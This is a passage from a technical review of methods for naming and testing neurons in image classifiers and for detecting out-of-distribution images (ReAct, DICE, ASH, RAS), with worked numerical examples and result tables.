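Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe each neuron with a formula that can combine concepts using AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts from single concepts, extends the best formulas by one concept at a time and keeps the ten with the highest intersection over union (IoU) at each step. They applied it to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes.

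The best single concept for one of these neurons was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17. The formula included tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places but excluded football fields, so the neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general. Averaged over all neurons, the IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase is expected because a longer formula has more freedom to fit. An average of 0.099 still leaves much of the neurons' behaviour undescribed.

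Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons and found that 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 neurons each had a recognisable theme, but the theme was not always in the list of concepts. One neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all of which have vertical rails. Ten formulas described one concept without another, such as water that is not blue. These resemble the encoded absences that Hesse and colleagues describe, but a formula only shows when the neuron is active, not whether blue suppresses it.

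Mu and Andreas used the descriptions to predict some errors correctly. The layer feeds the output layer directly, so they could look up which neurons have the largest weights to a class, read their formulas and edit a photograph accordingly. One neuron with a large weight to "clean room" (a dust-free laboratory or workshop) also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the label changed from "corridor" to "clean room". A neuron for non-blue water contributed to "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the label from "swimming hole" to "grotto".

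The blue water also misled several other networks trained on the same scenes, which suggests a bias in the training data. The igloo misled only the network that Mu and Andreas had analysed. They varied the size and position of the pasted pictures and found that the igloo worked quite reliably unless it was very small. A similar edit, meant to turn a street into a fire escape, was less reliable. These are selected examples without an overall success rate, so they show that a description can predict an error but not how often descriptions do so.

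La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) that such formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations. The output layer also receives the lower activations, which can add up to a large contribution. La Rosa and colleagues therefore divide a neuron's activations into several ranges and search for a separate formula for each.

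### Does a named neuron stay quiet without its concept?

A neuron detects a concept well if it activates when the concept is present and does not activate when it is absent. The second property matters more for out-of-class images. If a neuron labeled "beak" often activates on pictures without beaks, its contribution to "hummingbird" is poor evidence that the network found anything like a beak.

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) measured both properties in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*. They trained a ResNet50V2 to recognise ten kinds of scene and studied a layer of 64 neurons near the output. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. A logic program then searched a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories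 for a description that fits the objects in the first group but not those in the second, a kind of search called concept induction.

To test the names on new images, the researchers searched Google Images for each name. They confirmed a name if at least 80% of the images found with it (the target images) activated the neuron, and twenty names met this threshold. The researchers then used images they had set aside to compare the neuron's responses to target images with its responses to images found with the other names.

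| Name | Fired on target images | Fired on other images |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, bushes | 100% (of 27) | 25.4% |
| Open fireplace, coffee table | 80.7% | 15.1% |
| Crosswalk | 91.5% | 28.9% |
| Central reservation | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Lid, soap dispenser | 100% | 80.5% |

The paper defines firing as reaching 80% of the neuron's maximum, but its reported averages are inconsistent with that definition. For the crosswalk neuron, the threshold is 8.72. If 91.5% of the target images had reached it, the average activation across all target images would be at least 7.98, but the paper reports 4.17. A later paper from the same group gives matching percentages for any activation above zero, so the percentages here probably also count any activation above zero.

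Nineteen of the 20 neurons responded significantly more strongly to target images than to others. But a neuron can show this difference and still produce many false alarms, as the soap-dispenser neuron does.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with an Inception v3 network and another set of scenes. This time 32 of 64 neurons met the 80% criterion. Of these 32, however, 18 also fired on more than half of the other images. One neuron named "snowy mountain" fired on 95% of its target images and 52.57% of the others. (A few of the others may show mountains too, because "snow, mountain" was the name of a different neuron.)

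These two rates are enough to work out how much one firing tells us. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pictures show a snowy mountain. The neuron fires on 95 of these and on about 473 of the remaining 900. Of the 568 pictures on which it fires, only 95 show a snowy mountain, or 17%. The firing has raised the probability from 10% to 17%. In general, it multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{mountain} \mid \text{fires})}{P(\text{no mountain} \mid \text{fires})} = \frac{0.95}{0.5257} \times \frac{P(\text{mountain})}{P(\text{no mountain})}$$

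The ratio is about 1.8. A neuron that fired equally often with and without mountains would have a ratio of 1 and provide no evidence.

| Assumed share of snowy mountains | Probability if the neuron fires | Probability if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 17% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 64% | 9.5% |

The neuron provides stronger evidence when it doesn't fire. The odds of a mountain are then divided by about 9.5, because the neuron rarely fails to fire when a mountain is present. Firing is stronger evidence for the mountain-and-bushes neuron from the 2023 study, where it multiplies the odds by about 3.9. With an assumed share of 10%, this raises the probability to 30%, so the name is still wrong in most cases when the neuron fires.

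Several neurons together could provide stronger evidence. In the 2026 study, six neurons were named exactly "snowy mountain". If their false alarms were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 32, and all six firing would raise a probability of 10% to 78%. But neurons with the same name probably respond to some of the same misleading patterns, so the real figure should be lower.

### Weak and strong activations

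Counting every activation above zero treats weak and strong responses alike, although they contribute very different amounts to a logit. In the images that Sen Sarma and colleagues used for their statistical test, the mean activation of this snowy-mountain neuron was 5.58 on target images and 1.22 on the others. The neuron fired on 53% of the others, and the second mean includes the zeros from the rest, so the average activation in a false alarm was about 2.3. With a weight of 1, an average false alarm would add 2.3 points to a logit, compared with about 5.9 for an average firing on a target image. False alarms well above that average are the most likely to produce a confident wrong label.

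*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) reports false alarms at several thresholds, each a percentage of the neuron's maximum activation. The table gives the share of images without the concept that activated the neuron above each threshold. For a group of neurons, an image counted only if all of them exceeded the threshold.

| Name | Neurons | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
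|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet | 62 | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Central reservation | 43 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Skyscraper | 54 | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 54 | 47.4% | 7.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 54, 63 | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 26, 54, 63 | 13.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

False alarms become rare at high thresholds and when several neurons must fire together. However, the neurons are partly redundant because their false alarms tend to fall on the same images. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 individually fired above zero on 54.9%, 70.4% and 51.6% of the other images. If their false alarms were independent, all three would fire together on about 20% of those images, but they did so on 29.1%. Requiring more neurons to fire also misses more real skyscrapers. Three neurons fired together on 95.4% of the target images, and four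 on 80.6%.

The buffet neuron activates above the 20% threshold for 12.4% of pictures without a buffet. Dalal and colleagues interpret this figure as the chance that a detection is wrong, but that chance also depends on how common buffets are in the pictures. If one picture in a hundred shows a buffet and the neuron detects every buffet, about 92% of its detections are wrong.

The chance that a detection at a high threshold is wrong also depends on what share of real buffets exceed that threshold, and the study's main results include this rate only for activations above zero. Suppose again that 10% of pictures show a buffet. An activation above 40% of the neuron's maximum raises the probability of a buffet to 60% if half of the buffet pictures activate the neuron that strongly, but to just 13% if only 5% of them do.

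The rates also depend on the images. The researchers checked them on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, an annotated set of scenes, after paid workers had filled in missing labels. The building neurons had fewer false alarms on these photographs than on the Google images, but the buffet neuron exceeded the 20% threshold on 25.8% of photographs without a buffet, about twice the earlier 12.4%.

Averages like these probably understate how common strong false alarms are among confident errors. A picture without a hummingbird gets a confident "hummingbird" label because some of that class's neurons respond strongly to it, so selecting confident errors also selects for false alarms. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.8% amounts to 8,000 images in a million, and some of those may be the pictures whose labels need explaining.

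### Testing names with generated images

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of firing and discards names that fail a test. The method first keeps the neurons whose activation on the top 1% of images is much higher than their median activation. It then cuts out the most active regions of each neuron's top 20 images and sorts them into groups, so that a neuron can have more than one meaning. CLIP picks two candidate concepts for each group.

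An image generator draws pictures of each candidate concept to test whether the neuron detects it. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary test images do. One neuron had two candidate concepts, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Its activation rate was 0.98 for the first and 0.26 for the second, so the second was probably a mistake.

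In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for names from CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method. Part of this lead comes from a verification step, in which Ji and colleagues discard concepts with below-average rates and recompute the average over the rest. Without this step, the average was 72.9%.

The test measures whether the neuron fires on the concept, but not whether it also fires on other things. The strict threshold partly makes up for this, since only 1% of the ordinary test images can exceed it. Most of that 1% may still be images without the concept. For example, if 0.5% of the test images show a curly coat and 86% of those exceed the threshold, they account for 0.43 percentage points of the 1%, and more than half of the strong responses come from images without a curly coat.

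Synthetic pictures can also mislead people about what a neuron detects. People often name a neuron after its feature visualisation, a picture that an optimiser generates to maximise the neuron's activation. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone can manipulate a network so that these pictures show an arbitrary pattern unrelated to how the neuron behaves on photographs. This is possible because the optimiser's pictures differ from photographs, so a network can process the two differently.

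Accidental differences are a more likely problem for a developer who trusts the network's source, so it matters that Neuhaus and colleagues tested the features from their generated pictures on real photographs.

### An astronaut labelled "shovel"

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) explains a wrong label through concepts that can each involve many neurons. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT traced the label to two concepts, which the researchers describe as dirt and ski trousers. Dirt often appears in training photographs of shovels, and people shovelling snow often wear ski trousers.

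CRAFT finds such concepts by factorising activations. If each row of a table $A$ holds the activations for one piece of an image, the method looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

$$A \approx UW, \qquad U \geq 0,\ W \geq 0$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept, described by how strongly it involves each neuron, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one piece. All the numbers are zero or positive, so concepts can only add to each other, whereas a component in the neural PCA that found the feeder can also subtract. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that the method requires non-negative activations, which any network with ReLU provides. It also describes how CRAFT can split a concept into narrower ones and map where each concept appears in the picture.

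An invented example with three neurons shows how a logit is divided among the concepts. In it, a photograph contains two units of dirt and one of ski trousers.

| Neuron | One unit of dirt | One unit of ski trousers | Activation in the photograph | Weight to "shovel" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Dirt contributes 2 × (2×1 + 1×0.5) = 5 of the 8.5 points, and ski trousers contribute 1×0.5 + 3×1 = 3.5. Neuron B responds to both, and its 1.5 points divide into 1 for dirt and 0.5 for trousers, a split that a list of single neurons could not show.

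The two concepts match two causes of confident errors described earlier. The legs of the spacesuit look like padded trousers, so the network detects a familiar feature in an object that was probably not in its training data. The ground is a background feature that often accompanies shovels, and both concepts can be present without a blade or a handle.

This explanation is plausible, but the calculation doesn't fully support it. The factorisation shows that the photograph shares patterns of activation with pieces of other images, and a person looking at those pieces identifies them as dirt. The pattern might instead be grainy texture in general, including gravel and rough concrete. The surface of the Moon fits both descriptions, so photographs of gravel, concrete and garden soil without shovels would be needed to distinguish them. To test the wider claim, one could collect pictures of people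 in ski trousers standing on bare earth without a shovel, and count how many the network labels "shovel".

### Separating the meanings of a neuron

Sparse autoencoders are another answer to the objection that a neuron may respond to several concepts. An autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to reproduce its input. In this case, the input is the list of activations $h$, and the autoencoder describes it with a larger number of new units $z_m$, only a few of which should be active at once:

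$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + c), \qquad \hat h = \sum_m z_m d_m + d_0$$

Training adjusts the matrix $E$ and the lists $c$, $d_m$ and $d_0$ to minimise $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_m z_m$. The first term measures the error in the copy, and the second penalises active units. If clean rooms and igloos activate the same neuron, the autoencoder may achieve a lower total by using a separate unit for each than by using one unit for both.

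The new units still divide the logit into contributions, with one extra term for whatever the copy has missed:

$$f_k = b_k + \langle w_k, d_0\rangle + \sum_m z_m\,\langle w_k, d_m\rangle + \langle w_k,\ h - \hat h\rangle$$

Here $w_k$ is the list of weights to class $k$. If the last term is large, the active units do not fully explain the label, even if their names are clear.

An autoencoder can separate two meanings only if they produce different activations. Clean rooms and igloos, for example, must activate at least one other neuron differently, or activate the shared one to different degrees. If a hawk-moth's proboscis and a hummingbird's beak produce identical activations across the whole layer, they also produce identical values of $z$.

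Separating the meanings does not correct the label either, because the output layer still receives the original activations. In the corridor photograph, a unit named "igloo" might account for the contribution to "clean room", which would explain the error better. But the unit's name needs the same test as a neuron's, since an "igloo" unit that fires on half of all white objects is as weak a detector as the snowy-mountain neuron.

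### Output layers that a person can read

Even correct names are of limited use when there are 2,048 of them. Wong, Santurkar and Madry proposed in 2021 to make the output layer sparse, so that each class depends on few enough neurons for a person to read. The earlier layers stay as they are, and a new output layer learns from their activations with a penalty on its weights:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \sum_{k,j} |w_{kj}|$$

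The penalty on the absolute weights rises at the same rate however small a weight is, so a weight that hardly helps classification ends up at exactly zero. In the invented network, the weight of 0.5 from "red tube" to "truck" might become zero, while the weight of 2 to "hummingbird" would probably remain, because feeders help the network recognise hummingbirds in the training photographs. Adding a penalty on the squared weights makes the choice among similar neurons more stable.

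This makes a sparse layer useful for finding errors. If "hummingbird" depends on ten neurons and one of them responds to red tubes, a developer can see the problem before the model labels a photograph of a feeder "hummingbird". Fewer neurons also mean fewer chances to misread one. If each name has a 71% chance of being right, like the names raters checked for Bau and colleagues, and the errors are independent, a list of five will be entirely right only 18% of the time, and a list of twenty almost never.

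A sparse layer creates a new classifier, though, which may not label images for the same reasons as the original. The two may agree on most photographs of known objects because these contain plenty of evidence for their class. But on an out-of-class image, the original label could depend on a few small contributions that the sparse layer leaves out. Before using the sparse version to explain an error by the original network, one should check that it makes the same error with similar confidence.

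### Similar images as an explanation

Showing the training images most similar to the picture in question avoids the need for names. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) compares images by what contributes to the predicted class rather than by their raw activations. The method is also designed to avoid counting the same evidence twice when features overlap.

Purity is the share of a test image's eight nearest training images that belong to the predicted class. On TinyImageNet, it averaged 0.713 when neighbours were found using contributions and 0.654 using raw activations. For an Arabian camel that the network labelled correctly, the four neighbours shown for contributions were all camels, while those for raw activations included African elephants in similar surroundings.

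The same property makes the method misleading when the label is wrong. The network labelled a picket fence "space heater" with 0.90 confidence. The four neighbours by contribution were all space heaters, whose grids resemble the slats of a fence. A user who saw only these images would probably trust the label more. The neighbours by raw activation included two picket fences. Caicedo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest checking both kinds of neighbour.

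As in Rabinowitz and colleagues' attenuation hypothesis, contributions to "space heater", unlike raw activations, leave out features that have little weight for that class, including those that could identify the object as a fence. High purity therefore means that the picture resembles the predicted class in the features the network uses for it, which can be equally true of a correct label and a confident error.

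Picket fences are a trained class in this example, so the training set contains photographs of them. A fur seal or a doughnut has no correct neighbours in ImageNet's training set. Its neighbours by raw activation might be a mixture of classes, so the user would at least have some warning, but if the unknown object activates the same neurons as a known one, both searches will return images of the wrong class.

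## Changing neuron activations to test what drives the label

Researchers name a neuron by observing which images activate it, but this doesn't show that the neuron affects the label. Suppose the invented network had a neuron for green leaves with a weight of 0 to every class. Many photographs of hummingbirds show leaves, so this neuron would often be active when the label is "hummingbird", but setting it to zero wouldn't change the label. Setting the red-tube neuron to zero changes the feeder photograph's label to "bee".

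In the penultimate layer, the weights already show this difference. A neuron in an earlier layer affects the label through many other neurons, so researchers have to change its activation and run the rest of the network again. This isolates the neuron's effect better than pasting a patch into the picture, as Hesse and colleagues did, because a patch changes many neurons at once.

An intervention can still mislead. If two identical neurons shared the red tube's contributions equally, switching one off would lower the hummingbird logit from 7 to 4, and the label would stay "hummingbird" with a confidence of 0.89. Each neuron would seem unnecessary, although the label depends on the pair. An intervention can also put the network in a state that no real image produces. Even when the label changes, the experiment shows that the neuron matters but not what it responds to.

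### Switching off the units for a class

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested how removing units affects a classifier. They used a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene, and the units were the 512 channels of its last convolutional layer. Two hidden layers lie between these channels and the output neurons. They removed a unit by setting its output to zero, without retraining the network.

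Researchers tested how well the network could tell one class from all the others, weighting the two sets of images so that guessing would give 50% accuracy. They ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training images, then removed groups of units together and tested the network on new images.

| Units switched off | Accuracy for "ski resort" against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
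|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. A network that never used the label "ski resort" would score 50%, so this network, at 53.5%, has almost lost the ability to recognize ski resorts, while its accuracy over all scenes has hardly changed. The other classes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

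These units are therefore necessary for recognising ski resorts, and 20 of them account for most of their layer's contribution. But the experiment does not show whether a snowy mountain with trees and a farmhouse would get the label "ski resort". To explain a confident wrong label, researchers have to intervene on the network as it processes the mislabelled picture, as Neuhaus and colleagues did by using SpuFix to subtract the feeder's contributions.

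Bau and colleagues studied one kind of wrong label by making tiny changes to a photograph of a ski resort until the network called it a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas in places where the picture showed none of these things. Across 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class or the false one. This suggests that the units that normally support a class also produced the false label, although the researchers did not switch those units off to check.

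It is less clear how much a single unit matters. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit whose removal lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but cut accuracy for "youth hostel" by 23% and for "bedroom" by 15%. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) finds this kind of evidence unconvincing. It puts the average loss for a class at around 8%, and argues that a ResNet would probably still recognise aeroplanes fairly well without all 37 of its aeroplane units. This need not contradict the ski resort result, because Bau and colleagues chose their 20 units by measured effect, while the 37 aeroplane units are grouped only by their shared name.

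### Capping the strongest activations

Other researchers edit penultimate-layer activations to make unknown images easier to detect. How well an edit works is indirect evidence of why these images get such high scores.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, compared a ResNet-50's penultimate activations on ImageNet photographs with those on photographs of species from outside its classes. On the ImageNet photographs, the average activation was nearly the same for every neuron. On the unknown species, the averages varied much more, and a few neurons had very high ones. ReAct limits such neurons by capping every activation at a threshold $c$:

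$$\bar h_j = \min(h_j,\, c)$$

The developer sets $c$ so that, for example, 90% of the activations on in-class images lie below it. The output layer then computes the logits from the capped activations, and the system accepts or rejects the image based on the energy score.

A cap of 2 lowers the red-tube activation in the invented feeder photograph from 3 to 2. It doesn't change the bird photograph's activations, because none are above 2.

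| | Feeder, no cap | Feeder, cap of 2 | Bird, with or without cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird logit | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Energy score | 7.01 | 5.05 | 7.01 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.992 | 0.954 | 0.995 |

An energy threshold of 6 would now reject the feeder and accept the bird, but the network would still label the feeder "hummingbird" with a confidence of 0.954.

This example favours ReAct because the feeder activates its neuron more strongly than the bird activates any neuron. If the red-tube neuron had an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, it would still contribute 6 points, but the cap would not reduce that contribution. This case may be more realistic, because many of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs show a feeder, so the developer calculates the cap from activations that include a feeder's usual ones.

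Sun and colleagues tested ReAct on four collections of images from outside ImageNet's classes: species from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures. The table shows how the cap affects the average FPR95 and the accuracy on ImageNet.

| In-class activations below the cap | Cap | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99% | 2.25 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95% | 1.50 | 35.4% | 74.8% |
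| 90% | 1.00 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65% | 0.50 | 74.6% | 67.1% |

The cap of 2.25 affects only 1% of the activations on in-class images and leaves accuracy unchanged, but it lowers the FPR95 by almost 14 percentage points. So a few unusually strong activations must account for much of the unknown images' high scores in this network. Very low caps also remove the strong activations that distinguish known objects, which makes detection worse than with no cap.

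Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation causes some of the extreme activations, because it rescales every image with constants computed from the training set. When they computed the constants from a batch of unknown images instead, the extreme values disappeared. The AUROC for the iNaturalist species rose from 0.900 to 0.996, compared with 0.962 for ReAct. This isn't possible in practice, because it requires knowing in advance that the whole batch is unknown. Batch normalisation can't be the only cause, because networks with two other kinds of normalisation had similarly uneven activations. ReAct lowered the FPR95 from 66.3% to 51.6% with one and from 50.3% to 26.8% with the other.

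### Keeping only the largest contributions

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, edited the output weights instead of the activations. DICE averages each contribution over the training images:

$$V_{kj} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{kj}\,h_{ij}$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on training image $i$. It keeps the weights with the largest averages, sets the others to zero and computes the energy score from the new logits. With 70% of the weights set to zero, the average FPR95 on the same ResNet-50 and the same four collections fell from 58.4% to 34.8%. A later method, LINe, selects neurons in a similar way and keeps those that are important to the predicted class.

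The FPR95 depends heavily on which weights are kept. It was 76.3% when Sun and Li set a random 70% of the weights to zero, and 52.8% when they removed the smallest weights. On CIFAR-10, keeping the weights with the largest average contributions gave an FPR95 of 20.8%, while keeping the same number with the lowest gave 91.9%.

Sun and Li explain the improvement by a reduction in noise. On a known image, most of a logit comes from a small group of neurons. Unknown images also produce erratic contributions from many other neurons, which vary from image to image. If the contributions are independent, the variance of the logit is the sum of their variances $\sigma_j^2$, so leaving out a set of neurons $D$ reduces it by

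$$\sum_{j \in D} \sigma_j^2$$

The scores of unknown images then spread less widely, and fewer of them fall in the range of scores for known images. In this account, false confidence comes partly from many small contributions that add up by chance, while ReAct targets a few large activations. Both may contribute to false confidence, since combining the two methods lowered the FPR95 further, to 27.3%.

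DICE would not help with the invented feeder. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of hummingbirds, bees and trucks. Hummingbird photographs have the average activations from the GHOST example (1.5 for red tubes, 1 for petals and 2 for beaks), bees activate only the petal neuron, at 1, and trucks activate only the wheel neuron, at 3. The four largest average contributions are then wheel to truck (3), beak to hummingbird (2), red tube to hummingbird (1) and petal to bee (1). If DICE keeps only these four weights, the feeder and the bird both have logits of 6, 1.5 and 0, so any score computed from the logits is the same for both. DICE keeps the weight that causes the error because feeders are common in the training photographs.

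Results on real images also depend on which unknown images the researchers use. When Dietterich and Guyer tested DICE on unknown object classes with an ImageNet network, it did about as well as the ordinary maximum logit. *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (2024) points out that DICE ranks all the weights together, so it can set every weight of some classes to zero, and the edited network then never predicts those classes. The paper's variant removes the same share of weights from each class.

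### Pruning and rescaling

In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) introduced ASH, which needs no statistics from the training set. For each image, it sets the weakest activations to zero, often as many as 90% of them. One version, ASH-P, stops there. ASH-B gives all the surviving neurons the same activation, chosen so that the total stays as it was before pruning. ASH-S multiplies each survivor by

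$$\exp\left(\frac{\text{sum of activations before pruning}}{\text{sum of activations after pruning}}\right)$$

The next table gives the averages for a ResNet-50 on the same four collections of unknown images.

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no edit | 58.4% | 0.862 |
| ReAct | 31.4% | 0.930 |
| DICE | 34.8% | 0.908 |
| DICE and ReAct | 27.3% | 0.934 |
| ASH-P | 50.3% | 0.890 |
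| ASH-B | 22.7% | 0.951 |
| ASH-S | 22.8% | 0.951 |

ReAct lowers the strongest activations and ASH-S scales them up, yet both improve this network's detection of images outside its classes. Better detection after an edit therefore doesn't by itself show that the edit removed the cause of the false confidence.

The invented photographs show how ASH-S can separate two images for a reason unrelated to birds. Suppose it keeps only the strongest neuron in each. The feeder's activations sum to 4 before pruning and 3 afterwards, so the factor is exp(4/3), or 3.79, and the hummingbird logit becomes 22.8. For the bird, the sums are 3 and 2, the factor is 4.48 and the logit is 26.9. The bird scores higher only because its petal neuron held a larger share of the total activation. The edit improves the detector, but it also raises the feeder's softmax confidence in the wrong label from 0.992 to more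 than 0.9999999.

In a more extreme edit, Djurisic and colleagues set 65% of the activations to zero and replaced the rest with random numbers between 0 and 10. The FPR95 was 45.4%, still better than with no edit, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.1% to 72.2%. So for most photographs of known objects, the label depends more on which neurons are among the strongest than on their exact activations.

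### When the same edits fail

Most of these results come from one type of network. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested the methods on eight combinations of dataset and network and found that each method's performance varied widely. The table gives the FPR95 for four of the combinations. The first network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the others on ImageNet. The unknown images include classes similar to the known ones, so the figures for ResNet-50 differ from those above. SCALE is a successor to ASH-S that multiplies all the activations without pruning any, and RAS is Guglielmo and Masana's own method.

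| Method | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no edit | 48.2% | 50.5% | 93.3% | 88.5% |
| ReAct | 51.1% | 42.5% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| DICE | 57.9% | 54.1% | 95.3% | 65.2% |
| ASH-S | 77.5% | 35.1% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| SCALE | 71.8% | 34.0% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| RAS | 40.2% | 40.9% | 45.3% | 55.2% |

On the CIFAR-10 network, all four older methods did worse than the unedited energy score, even though Guglielmo and Masana report them at their best settings.

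They trace one failure to negative activations. SCALE multiplies the activations by $\exp(r)$, where $r$ is the sum of all activations divided by the sum of the strongest ones. With ReLU, no activation is negative, so $r$ is at least 1 and SCALE always amplifies. ConvNeXt networks and vision transformers have no ReLU at the penultimate layer, so activations there can be negative. If four activations are 4, 1, −3 and −3 and only the first counts as strong, $r$ is −1/4 and the factor is 0.78, so SCALE shrinks the activations. Even in networks with ReLU, SCALE's theory depends on the activations having a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation on known images than on unknown ones. Guglielmo and Masana found the opposite in three of four standard test settings.

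RAS, short for Ranked Activation Shift, uses the order of the activations instead of a threshold:

1. Sort the activations of each training image by size, then average the values at each rank. This gives one reference list for the whole network.
2. For a new image, replace its strongest activation with the highest value in the list, its second strongest with the second highest, and so on.
3. Compute the energy score from the new activations.

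Suppose the reference list for the invented network is 2.5, 1, 0 and 0. The feeder's red-tube activation falls from 3 to 2.5, which lowers the hummingbird logit from 7 to 6. The bird's beak activation rises from 2 to 2.5, which raises its logit from 7 to 8.5. After the edit, images differ only in which neurons hold the four values. The same kind of edit lowered the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy only from 76.2% to 76.0%, which fits Djurisic and colleagues' result with random activations.

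Guglielmo and Masana then tested the two parts of the method separately. In the ImageNet ResNet-50, lowering only the activations above the reference raised the average AUROC by 0.020, and raising only those below it increased the AUROC by 0.022. Doing both increased it by 0.029. So unusually strong activations are only part of what makes unknown images hard to detect. On CIFAR-10, however, lowering alone increased the average AUROC by 0.015, while the full method increased it by only 0.002.

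RAS improved detection on ImageNet because it made the energy scores vary less among known images and among unknown ones. The standard deviation fell from 4.38 to 3.12 for known images and from 2.48 to 1.87 for unknown ones. Detection improved although the two averages moved closer together, from 17.16 to 16.94 for known images and from 12.31 to 12.55 for unknown ones.

In the ImageNet ResNet-50, the strongest activations were higher on unknown images than on known ones, as Sun and colleagues had observed. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, they were lower, which fits Dietterich and Guyer's view that unknown objects mostly lack the features of known ones. This difference may explain why capping activations helps the ResNet-50 but not the ResNet-18. It also means that the explanation "a few activations are too strong" doesn't apply to all image classifiers.

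### Statistics lost in averaging

In many convolutional networks, each penultimate activation is the average of a feature map over all its positions. The output layer can therefore receive the same value from a small, strong response as from a weak one spread over the whole picture. For example, in a map with 49 positions, a value of 49 at one position and 0 elsewhere has the same average as a value of 1 everywhere.

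Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, recover some of this information by replacing each neuron's average $\mu_j$ with either the maximum of its map or

$$\mu_j + \gamma\,\sigma_j$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation across the map and $\gamma$ is a constant. They feed the new values to the existing output layer, or compare them with those of the nearest training images. On Swin-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet, the comparison with training images had an FPR95 of 69.1% with ordinary averages and 37.2% with the standard deviations added. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 49.6%.

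The same researchers' other method, *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), leaves the activations unchanged and multiplies the detection score by a factor. This factor is the sum of one statistic per neuron (the average, standard deviation or maximum of its activation map), with every value capped. On a ResNet-50, Catalyst combined with ReAct had an FPR95 of 17.0%, compared with 21.9% for SCALE. The gain was marginal when a CIFAR-10 network had to reject CIFAR-100 images. Hassan and colleagues suspect the network represents the two sets too similarly.

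The factor would not help tell the invented photographs apart. With averages capped at 2, it is 2 + 1 = 3 for the feeder and 1 + 2 = 3 for the bird. Catalyst's results show that known and unknown images differ in their overall activation, but they don't test what drives the label, because the factor changes only the detection score.

The tests of DAVIS also suggest that results can differ between two versions of the same architecture. Hassan and colleagues report an FPR95 of 50.3% for the unedited energy score on ConvNeXt-B, while Guglielmo and Masana report 93.3%. The two groups shared three collections of unknown images but otherwise used different ones, which can't explain the whole gap. Even if every image in Guglielmo and Masana's other two collections had passed the threshold, the figures from DAVIS would imply an average of only about 70% to 75%. The trained networks or the image preparation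 must therefore have differed too.

### Better detection is not yet an explanation

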